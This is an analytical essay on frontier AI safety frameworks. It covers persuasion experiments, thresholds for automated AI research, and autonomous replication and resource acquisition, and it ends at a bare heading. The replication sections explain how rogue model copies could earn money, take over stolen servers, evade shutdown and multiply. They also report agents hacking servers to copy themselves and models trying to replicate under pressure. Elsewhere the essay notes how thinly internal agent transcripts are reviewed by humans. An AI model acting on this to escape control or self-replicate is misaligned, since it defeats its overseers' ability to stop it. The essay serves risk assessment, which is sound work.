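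Karnofsky proposes a different kind of threshold for his persuasion tripwire, based on whether a model can dramatically increase the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion. He measures this as the effect per dollar spent, such as the number of people who change their vote. This has a big advantage over a laboratory score because campaigns can already persuade voters with advertisements and canvassers, so a model adds to the danger only if it does so much more cheaply or on a much larger scale. The threshold applies only to mass influence, though, because the average cost per person doesn't matter much to an attacker who needs one password.

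### Experiments on political opinion

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), is also the most useful on what makes a model persuasive. It included three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

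The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, prompt and training would produce a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. These figures are changes in average agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides. A ten-point shift could mean everyone moved from 50 to 60, or one person in ten moved from 0 to 100.

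Personal information added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect in these experiments, though many people worry that AI will tailor arguments to each voter's personality and circumstances. An instruction to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. In the most persuasive setups, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16.0%. But when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, so the false claims look like a by-product of making more claims. A developer that removed them might therefore leave most of the persuasive ability in place.

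How a model was trained mattered more than its size. A tenfold increase in training computing power predicted a persuasive effect only 1.6 points larger, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, draft at least twelve replies at every turn, and used a second model to pick the most persuasive one. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

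That result complicates both sides' arguments. OpenAI can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer, so monitoring after release covers less of the danger than it seems. But a capability threshold for frontier models wouldn't apply to the small model either, and a frontier model gives a determined propagandist less uplift if a free one is nearly as good.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with skilled people. It was first published in June 2026 and has since gained a follow-up. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Three of the four experiments concerned ten UK policy questions. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI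 moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. For the coached round, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, including how it would have replied at any point in their own past conversations. In an analysis that treats each experiment separately, the AI's lead over debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1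 after it, though the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Limiting the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, closed the gap between it and the coached debaters. Without these limits, it averaged 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when limited. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

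This matters for the insider route because a phone call happens at the speed of speech, so a model that calls a technician loses most of the advantage that let it beat the debaters. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion, and an attacker can run hundreds of copies. But skill at arguing about policy may be a poor predictor of skill at impersonating a colleague, which none of these experiments tested.

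In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6%. This is good evidence that a model can change what people do as well as what they say, but only when agreeing costs them less than a pound.

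Changes in opinion may also be poor predictors of action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions without revealing that this was the goal. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, that work showed that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information do less to produce political action than to change minds. An evaluator who ranks models by opinion change could therefore misidentify the most dangerous one.

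None of this is close to the old Critical threshold. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. That is a large difference, but about half of the opponents who talked to the AI still didn't support the policy, even though they had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

### Manipulation in finance, health and policy

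Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They measured whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy) separately from how often the model used manipulative tactics (propensity).

About a third of the participants read cards that argued for one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as promoting a risky investment fund or one of two food supplements. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version, while in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or staking part of a bonus on their investment plan. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious.

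The model did best in finance, where both versions beat the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences, reversing them, and getting people to stake their bonus. In public policy, both versions changed beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition, but not reliably more willing to donate. The results were weakest in health, where only the version told to manipulate reversed more preferences than the cards did, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

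The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its policy messages when the researchers asked for them and in 8.8% when they didn't, but the two sets of messages were often about equally effective. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in the intended direction, while attacks on an out-group correlated with more. These correlations were exploratory and don't establish that the tactics caused the differences, but they suggest that counting manipulative messages is a poor substitute for measuring their effects on people.

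The efficacy results don't isolate manipulation, because participants may have found some of the model's arguments good. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the details of the investments. The results also don't show how much real harm the model could do, since researchers can't ethically talk people into ruinous decisions. The study does establish that a single score would mislead, because results in one domain didn't predict results in another, and participants in India differed from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Google has a workable test for its manipulation level, but these results don't indicate what score would correspond to severe harm.

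### Duration, cost and reach

Persuasive effects last for weeks but mostly fade within a year. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their later policy experiments, a median of ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The extra generosity towards Save the Children had also disappeared about four and a half months later. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

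The rapid fading of persuasive effects matters more in some threat models than in others. It is a serious obstacle to a slow effort to change a country's values, a smaller one to swaying voters in the last week of an election, and no obstacle to getting someone to reveal a password.

For mass influence, getting people to talk to a chatbot is harder than making the chatbot persuasive. In two survey experiments with 10,417 Americans, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots built on two versions of Claude were about as persuasive as videos made by human advocates and campaigns. They then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. One campaign, which offered a dollar for taking part, reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the person sent at least two messages, a rate of less than 1%.

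Their cost estimates are the nearest thing to a test of Karnofsky's threshold. The formula is simple:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / chance that this changes the person's position

Recruiting unpaid participants through Meta advertisements cost $3.68 per conversation, including running the model. With a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, that is about $74 per persuaded voter ($3.68 / 0.05). Paying people to chat lowered this to between $48 and $53. Chen and colleagues estimated $100 per persuaded voter for conventional video advertisements.

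The comparison favors chatbots. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot works as well in real life as in a survey, but that a video loses 99% of its effect, the estimate of the most pessimistic of 12 experts. The median expert thought a video would keep 14% of its effect, which would cut its cost per persuaded voter from $100 to about $7. Chatbots would then be roughly seven to ten times more expensive than the advertising they are supposed to replace. Chatbots were also hard to scale. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes.

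More persuasive models would change this assessment less than one might expect. Suppose "dramatically" in Karnofsky's threshold meant a cost of $10, a tenth of the $100 estimate. Even with the cheapest recruitment method, at $2.39 per conversation, a chatbot would need a lasting effect of about 24 percentage points to meet the threshold.

The price of reaching people matters far more. Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, and almost all the remaining cost was for finding people willing to talk. Whoever controls a popular assistant already has an audience, so with the same 5-point effect they would pay about $1 per persuaded voter, a hundredth of the estimate for advertisements. The effect might be smaller if people had asked about something else, but it would have to shrink about a hundredfold before the cost advantage disappeared.

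The most worrying version of mass influence probably involves the developer itself, or someone who has secretly altered its model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. OpenAI's preferred safeguard, monitoring its customers for misuse, does not address this risk. A threshold in the company's own framework wouldn't do much either unless outsiders could check how the assistant handles politics.

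### The case for a separate category

The insider route is the strongest reason for a separate category. It ends in a blackout or an epidemic, which every framework already counts as severe, and it doesn't require a lasting change of mind or a large audience. Society also has less time to respond, because an attacker can use the password within minutes. OpenAI's two main objections to a persuasion category are about public opinion, so neither applies here.

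Testers should treat the phone call as a step in the cyber threat model, since most of persuasion's effect on the estimate in the worked example came through that step. But a cyber team has no reason to test whether a model can persuade laboratory suppliers or the staff who oversee it. OpenAI's entry for long-range autonomy doesn't fill this gap, because it leaves out criminals who plan the attack themselves and use the model only to make the call.

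The case for tracking persuasion is strongest where a model might trick a technician into sharing a password, but there is little evidence about that situation. The experiments tested whether models could sway strangers' opinions on policy, small donations and choices about invented investments. A technician has training, a rule against sharing passwords and a job to lose. Until someone measures how often models get past such people, compared with skilled human impostors, any binding threshold would be close to a guess. Persuasion should therefore be a Research Category for now. One team could then test the general skill and pass the results to the cyber, biology and oversight teams.

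Individual manipulation doesn't need its own severe-harm category, but it is a good reason to test products in the domains and countries where people use them, as Google DeepMind has begun to do, and to hold companies responsible for the results. Whether mass influence needs a category is less clear. Its direct path to severe harm is plausible but hard to quantify, and current chatbots are not clearly cheaper than ordinary advertising. Mass influence deserves an exploratory entry that uses Karnofsky's cost measure, with a separate figure for an actor who already controls a popular assistant.

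## Automated AI research

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have binding thresholds for automated AI research. Unlike persuasion, writing better training code for a developer doesn't directly harm anyone. The companies list this ability because AI research produces new models, which bring new dangerous capabilities. If models speed up the research, a model that can black out a power grid might arrive well before anyone has built safeguards for it.

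OpenAI worries that risks, including risks to human control of the AI system itself, could emerge faster than its oversight practices can identify and mitigate them. Google also worries about theft, because someone who stole a model that can automate AI research could use it to build more powerful ones. In the extreme case, some economic models predict that automation could compress many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

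### From faster research to severe harm

The threat model has six steps:

1. Models take over a large share of the work of AI research.
2. The research as a whole goes faster.
3. Faster research produces better models sooner.
4. The better models speed up the research again.
5. Dangerous capabilities arrive before safeguards and oversight are ready.
6. Someone misuses one of these capabilities, or a poorly controlled model causes the harm itself.

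The route could stop at the first step if models remain good at carrying out experiments but poor at thinking of them. It could also stop at the second, because speeding up part of a process only helps until the rest becomes the bottleneck. Amdahl's law gives the limit:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the original time spent on work that AI can speed up, and k is how many times faster that work becomes. If s is 80% and k is 10, the work as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the whole would go only five times faster. Anthropic has already run into this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing more of the code.

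AI also can't simply speed up experiments. A training run that needs three weeks on all the available chips takes three weeks, no matter how quickly a model wrote the code. Better researchers can partly compensate by designing smaller experiments or dropping bad ideas earlier, so a shortage of chips slows research without putting a fixed limit on it.

Faster research might still fail to produce better models if the largest training runs need more chips and electricity than anyone can supply. According to The Decoder, one of Anthropic's three scenarios for the future is a stall of this kind, but the company considers it unlikely because it has not seen progress flatten so far.

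In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR presented *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which models whether the feedback from the fourth step could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. In a simple version of the problem, acceleration continues if research gets faster more quickly than it gets harder. Suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each new improvement of the same size needs 1.3 times as much research as the last, the second generation takes 10.4 months, the third takes 9, and the pace keeps increasing. If each improvement needs 1.7 times as much research, the second generation takes 13.6 months and the third takes 15.4, so progress slows even though AI keeps making research faster. A shortage of chips weakens the feedback by reducing the 1.5-fold speedup.

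Safeguards might also keep up, because models can speed up safety research too. Figures Anthropic published in September 2026 are only mildly encouraging. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the computing power for research that AI itself was driving. Anthropic acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing many chips. But human attention is scarce. Around 30,000 agents (models working through long tasks with tools) were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's main internal platform. Its monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them.

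### The thresholds compared

Developers base some thresholds for automated AI research on what a model can do and others on how fast the company or the whole field is progressing.

| Threshold | Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model's impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to their 2024 baseline | Help to researchers |
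| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Ability or pace |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | People have used the model to accelerate AI development, and AI progress is substantially faster than its historical rate | Pace |
| Google, automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | Ability |
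| Anthropic | Two tests: whether the model can substitute for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, and whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress, which the company judges against a sustained doubling | Ability and pace |

OpenAI's example for the Critical level is an improvement like that from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. At this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. The High level requires only stronger security, so a model can reach it without any new restriction on how OpenAI's own researchers use the model. OpenAI treats High as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the larger investments that Critical will require.

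Google recommends security level 3 for its acceleration threshold and level 4 for its automation threshold, on a scale based on work by the research organization RAND. The acceleration threshold gets the lower level because Google expects acceleration to come from many models built into a company's workflows, so stolen weights alone would be less useful. A model that could replace a whole research team would be far more useful to a thief with enough chips.

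Measures of pace detect acceleration only after it has happened, which is a serious drawback. If "several months" means three, a developer would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before meeting OpenAI's pace condition. OpenAI's other condition, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning. Google's acceleration level has no such alternative, so an earlier warning has to come from the alert thresholds that Google sets below its critical levels.

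### One laboratory, six verdicts

Suppose a laboratory's models used to gain 10 points a year on a general capability index, and each new generation took 20 weeks to produce. Over the past six months, the rate has been 18 points a year. Staff attribute 6 of the 8 extra points to AI and 2 to a better supply of data. Every researcher finds the newest model more useful than an excellent mid-career engineer would be. But people still choose the research questions, and no team could hand all of its work over to AI.

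| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Crossed | Researchers get at least as much help as the threshold describes |
| OpenAI, Critical | Missed | A generation now takes about 11 weeks instead of 4, and no model is a superhuman researcher |
| Google, acceleration | Probably crossed | Progress is 80% faster, though Google gives no figure for "substantially" |
| Google, automation | Missed | No team could hand over all its work |
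| Anthropic, substitution | Missed | The model can't replace the researchers |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Missed | AI accounts for a pace of 16 points a year, or 1.6 times the old rate |

The last result depends on which baseline the laboratory chooses and how much of the increase it credits to AI. If it chose a slower period, with a gain of 9 points a year, and credited AI with the whole increase, the ratio would be exactly 2 and the same model would reach the threshold without being any more dangerous.

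Conversely, a laboratory's model might be able to do all the work of any team at the same cost, but progress might continue at its old rate because every project is waiting for chips. That model would reach Google's automation level but not its acceleration level. It would still be dangerous if someone with plenty of chips stole it, so an assessor needs at least one measure of the model's ability and one of the pace of progress.

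### Anthropic's figures and METR's assessment

Anthropic said in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was not close to substituting for the company's researchers and did not meet the test for dramatic acceleration. In September the company introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, developed by the research group Epoch AI. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that it completed most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or did large portions under close direction in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

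These figures don't contradict the July finding, because the index measures who does the work and is weak evidence of how fast it gets done. By Amdahl's law, if the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 35% faster. The gain could be much larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because the tasks it leads still take time and supervision.

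The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week investigation with access to confidential data and staff. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year.

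Whether this amounts to a doubling caused by AI depends on the baseline. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, its contribution since October 2025 brings the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, which is less than double. But Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025, so the ratio would be higher compared with a company that had no AI help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration looks crossed. That judgement is reasonable given these numbers, but they aren't enough to confirm it.

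In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Both this figure and the 1.9 could be roughly right. If AI made the work that takes up half of research time 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go about 1.8 times faster. It is also quite possible that employees overestimate how much AI helps them. In either case, an assessor who used reported productivity to measure progress would badly overestimate it.

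METR's finding is limited too, because the index mostly reflects well-specified tasks. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of model training. People were still in charge and used AI mainly as a research assistant.

### OpenAI's figures and an outside test

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. It published more detailed measurements on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026), and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives the main results. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.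 OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may be due to researchers changing which tasks they delegate. Without help, the agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. This is very close to the wording of OpenAI's High threshold, and if those 28 are typical, OpenAI has probably crossed it. But a poll about preferences is weak evidence of actual impact, and the threshold refers to a highly capable engineer, who is harder to match than an ordinary one.

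Where new ideas come from is a better guide to the Critical level. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for the main stage of training credited people with all the central ideas they identified. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, some of the same researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. One said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Some staff complained of sloppy output that needed close checking, and one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

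In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested idea generation without relying on a company's reports about itself. In their test, InnovationEval, agents tried to invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human-made technique trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. This early version of the test used only one technique for comparison, so a different one might give a quite different percentage.

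The outside test and the company figures conflict less than they appear to, because agents can save researchers a great deal of time while being poor at producing a whole new method alone. That combination would put a developer at or near OpenAI's High level and Google's acceleration level, but still some way from full automation. Research may therefore be accelerating even if agents do poorly on a test of autonomous research.

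### Evidence that outsiders can't check

For most categories, a developer has to assume that attackers will work harder than its own testers to get the most out of a model. Google points out that nobody else is likely to put much more effort into using its models for AI research than Google does. It therefore allows itself to use its own rate of progress as evidence, alongside ordinary tests. This is sensible, because a company's records of real research are more informative than a set of artificial tasks. But the records are confidential, and the company that holds them also decides whether it has crossed its own threshold.

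In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

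In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

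Even METR's readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason deserves some weight, because spreading the methods would make the danger in question worse. But it is a much stronger reason to withhold the methods than to withhold a ratio such as 1.97, from which a competitor could learn almost nothing about how to achieve it.

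A developer has commercial reasons to overstate its figures, since high numbers may impress investors, and to understate them, since crossing a threshold can bring burdensome duties. An assessor should therefore ask for the baseline period, the method of attributing progress to AI and the full range of estimates, and have an outside evaluator with access to the records confirm the verdict. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to that of employees. OpenAI has called for mandatory reporting, which would help more because a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants.

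### A category and a multiplier

The case for a separate category is mostly practical. Neither a biology team nor a cyber team will measure how fast its employer's research is going. The category also needs different safeguards, because refusing dangerous requests from customers does nothing about a model that speeds up research inside the company. Protecting the weights and supervising internal agents both help.

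The argument for treating automated research as a multiplier is that it causes harm through the other categories, so adding a separate amount for it would count the same harm twice. Acceleration changes the date in each forecast. Suppose a developer expects a dangerous biological capability in 24 months and needs 18 months to prepare safeguards. If progress becomes twice as fast, the capability arrives in 12 months and the safeguards are six months late. If safety work also becomes 1.5 times as fast, the safeguards take 12 months and are ready just in time.

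"Multiplier" is slightly misleading, because doubling the pace of research doesn't double the risk from a model that already exists. In the example, the faster pace turns a six-month margin into a six-month gap, which could far more than double the risk. If the margin were five years, the faster pace might hardly matter.

Developers should use both the category, to determine security, internal supervision and when to pause, and the measured pace, to inform forecasts and testing schedules for every other category. Google already allows for part of this, since it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds when progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates, a buffer meant to last six months would last just over three.

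## Resource acquisition and autonomous replication

Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability of a model to copy itself, keep itself running and obtain resources without human help. Automated research runs on a developer's own computers, where staff can switch it off, but a model that replicates itself might run on machines the developer doesn't know about. Developers used to treat this ability as one of the main dangers of frontier AI. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have demoted it and Google has stopped naming it, while models have become much better at it in tests.

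### Four abilities

METR's original definition had four parts. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, asked whether a system could make money, turn money into computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and notice when a strategy had failed and try another. For drawing up a list, a slightly different division is more useful:

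1. Money: earning it through work or trade, or stealing it.
2. Computing power: renting machines or breaking into them.
3. Copying: moving the weights and supporting software to a new machine and getting them to run.
4. Persistence: staying in operation when people try to stop it.

The first two make up resource acquisition. A model could be good at these without ever copying itself, like a trading program that accumulates money in one account. A model can also copy itself without earning any money if someone gives it a second machine. Pan, Dai and colleagues demonstrated such copying in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), where a fairly small open model succeeded in 70% of attempts.

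METR's list does not include escaping from the developer. Kinniment and colleagues left it out because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had leaked or stolen the weights. Escape is also unnecessary for a model whose developer publishes its weights.

### How a population of copies would grow

In 2024 METR described "rogue replication" as a separate class of threat, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, according to Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. A route of this kind to severe harm has six steps:

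1. A model's weights get outside its developer's control, because someone publishes, leaks or steals them or because the model copies them out.
2. A copy starts running without supervision.
3. The copy earns or steals more than its computing costs.
4. It spends the surplus on more machines, or breaks into them, and starts more copies.
5. Enough copies survive people's attempts to shut them down.
6. The population causes severe harm, either on its own initiative or for whoever released it.

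Steps 3 to 5 decide whether the population grows. If the copies rent their machines and spend everything they earn on more of them, then:

next month's copies = this month's copies × r × (1 − d)

Here r is what a copy earns for each dollar of computing it uses, and d is the share of copies that people shut down each month. The population grows only if r × (1 − d) is greater than 1. The table starts with 100 copies and uses invented figures.

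| Earned per dollar of computing | Shut down each month | Monthly growth factor | Copies after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | 20% | 0.88 | 22 |
| $1.50 | 20% | 1.2 | about 890 |
| $1.50 | 40% | 0.9 | 28 |
| $3.00 | 40% | 1.8 | about 116,000 |

Small changes in earnings or shutdowns determine whether the population of copies stays a nuisance and dies out or grows very large. Defenders therefore don't have to find every copy. In the second row, raising the monthly shutdown rate from 20% to just over a third would stop the growth.

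Air and colleagues give cloud prices of $1 to $2 an hour for the hardware that runs the smaller open models they tested, and $5 to $8 for the largest one. A copy running continuously would have to earn roughly $730 to $1,460 a month to run a smaller model, or $3,650 to $5,840 to run the largest. Many people earn that much from remote freelance work, but they have bank accounts, references and a legal name, which a copy may lack. Earnings per copy would also fall as the number of copies grew, because thousands of them would be selling the same service or running the same scam. The formula therefore overstates long-run growth.

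A copy running on stolen computing power pays nothing for its machine, so it only has to replace itself before someone removes it. In the tests by Air and colleagues, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that lasted ten days and tried once an hour would get 240 attempts, and one success among them would keep the population level. A low success rate in a test is therefore much less reassuring here than it would be for a biological weapon, and the supply of suitable machines matters far more than the success rate.

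That supply is currently one of the weakest parts of the route. Few servers reachable from the internet have the graphics processors a capable model needs, and Air and colleagues think finding ones a model could also break into is probably the main bottleneck. For a frontier model, step 1 is another serious obstacle, since the model or an accomplice has to get very large, well-guarded files out of the company and then find hardware that can run them.

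Step 6 has a different weakness, which is that it is vague. Kinniment and colleagues suggest that thousands or millions of copies with years of running time could train better successors, improve at designing biological weapons, run ransomware and blackmail on a huge scale, or pay people to commit crimes. All of these are possible, but Kinniment and colleagues don't estimate how likely or damaging any of them would be, and several depend on another dangerous capability.

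*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds an evolutionary argument that copies better at making money or avoiding detection will outnumber the rest. This requires copies to differ in ways that they pass on. Copies with the same weights and software have no such differences, so the argument applies only once copies start to modify themselves or their instructions.

### Tests of the separate parts

In METR's first tests, now mostly of historical interest, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and an early version of Claude and gave them 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to obtaining a consenting student's university login with a phishing email. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing task, one agent took more than a hundred actions but researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the target. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the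 agents were far from being able to replicate in the wild, but warned that the results gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

The UK AI Security Institute later built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations covering the stages of replication. In some, a model has to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

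The models did best on simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto machines and keep their access. A real attempt would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

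Scores on such tests also depend on how testers count success. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families, using a measure that gives credit if any of ten attempts works. A model that succeeds on only 7% of independent attempts would score about 50% on that measure. The measure is fair when a model can easily retry, but would be misleading for a step where one failure alerts a bank or closes an account.

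### Copying and hacking together

Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, tested the stages as a single task instead of scoring them separately. Their agents had to break into a server, copy a working model onto it and start it. Open models copied themselves in up to a third of the attempts they didn't refuse. Commercial models have no access to their own weights, so they installed an open model instead. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, rarely succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded about four times in five.

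In a separate demonstration, an open model spread from one machine to three others, on three continents, in under three hours. The researchers gave a single instruction at the start. Each new copy then attacked the next machine until the researchers ended the experiment.

These results are a good reason to stop treating copying as the hard part, at least for models that run on modest hardware. They are much weaker evidence about whether a copy could survive outside a test environment. The researchers built the servers, gave each one a single, easily exploited flaw and no layers of defence, made sure it had suitable processors, and told the agents which machine to attack. No agent had to pay for anything or outlast a security team. But the researchers didn't train any model for the task, so their figures aren't an upper limit.

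A model's propensity to replicate without being asked seems to depend heavily on the situation. This propensity matters little if a criminal instructs the model to replicate. The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had control of a computing cluster and were under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar scenario, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the agent's services to reclaim resources.

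### Tests of running a business

None of these experiments measures r, the ratio of earnings to computing costs, but tests of running a business come closer. In Vending-Bench, a model manages a simulated vending-machine company, and in Project Vend, Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small shop in its office. In both, the model has to buy stock, set prices and stay solvent over a long period, which is harder to fake than answering questions about commerce.

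For this threat model, an assessor should compare the model's profit with the cost of running it. Suppose a model makes $500 a month from its shop. That would be a respectable result for a test of business skill, but it wouldn't pay for even the cheapest of the machines priced above. An unsupervised copy might earn less, because it would have to open its own accounts and raise its own starting capital, and would have no staff to restock the shelves. It might also earn more by stealing, which a test of honest trade doesn't measure. An assessor therefore needs both a trading test and a controlled test of fraud, with play money and consenting or simulated victims, before estimating r.

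### How the frameworks place it

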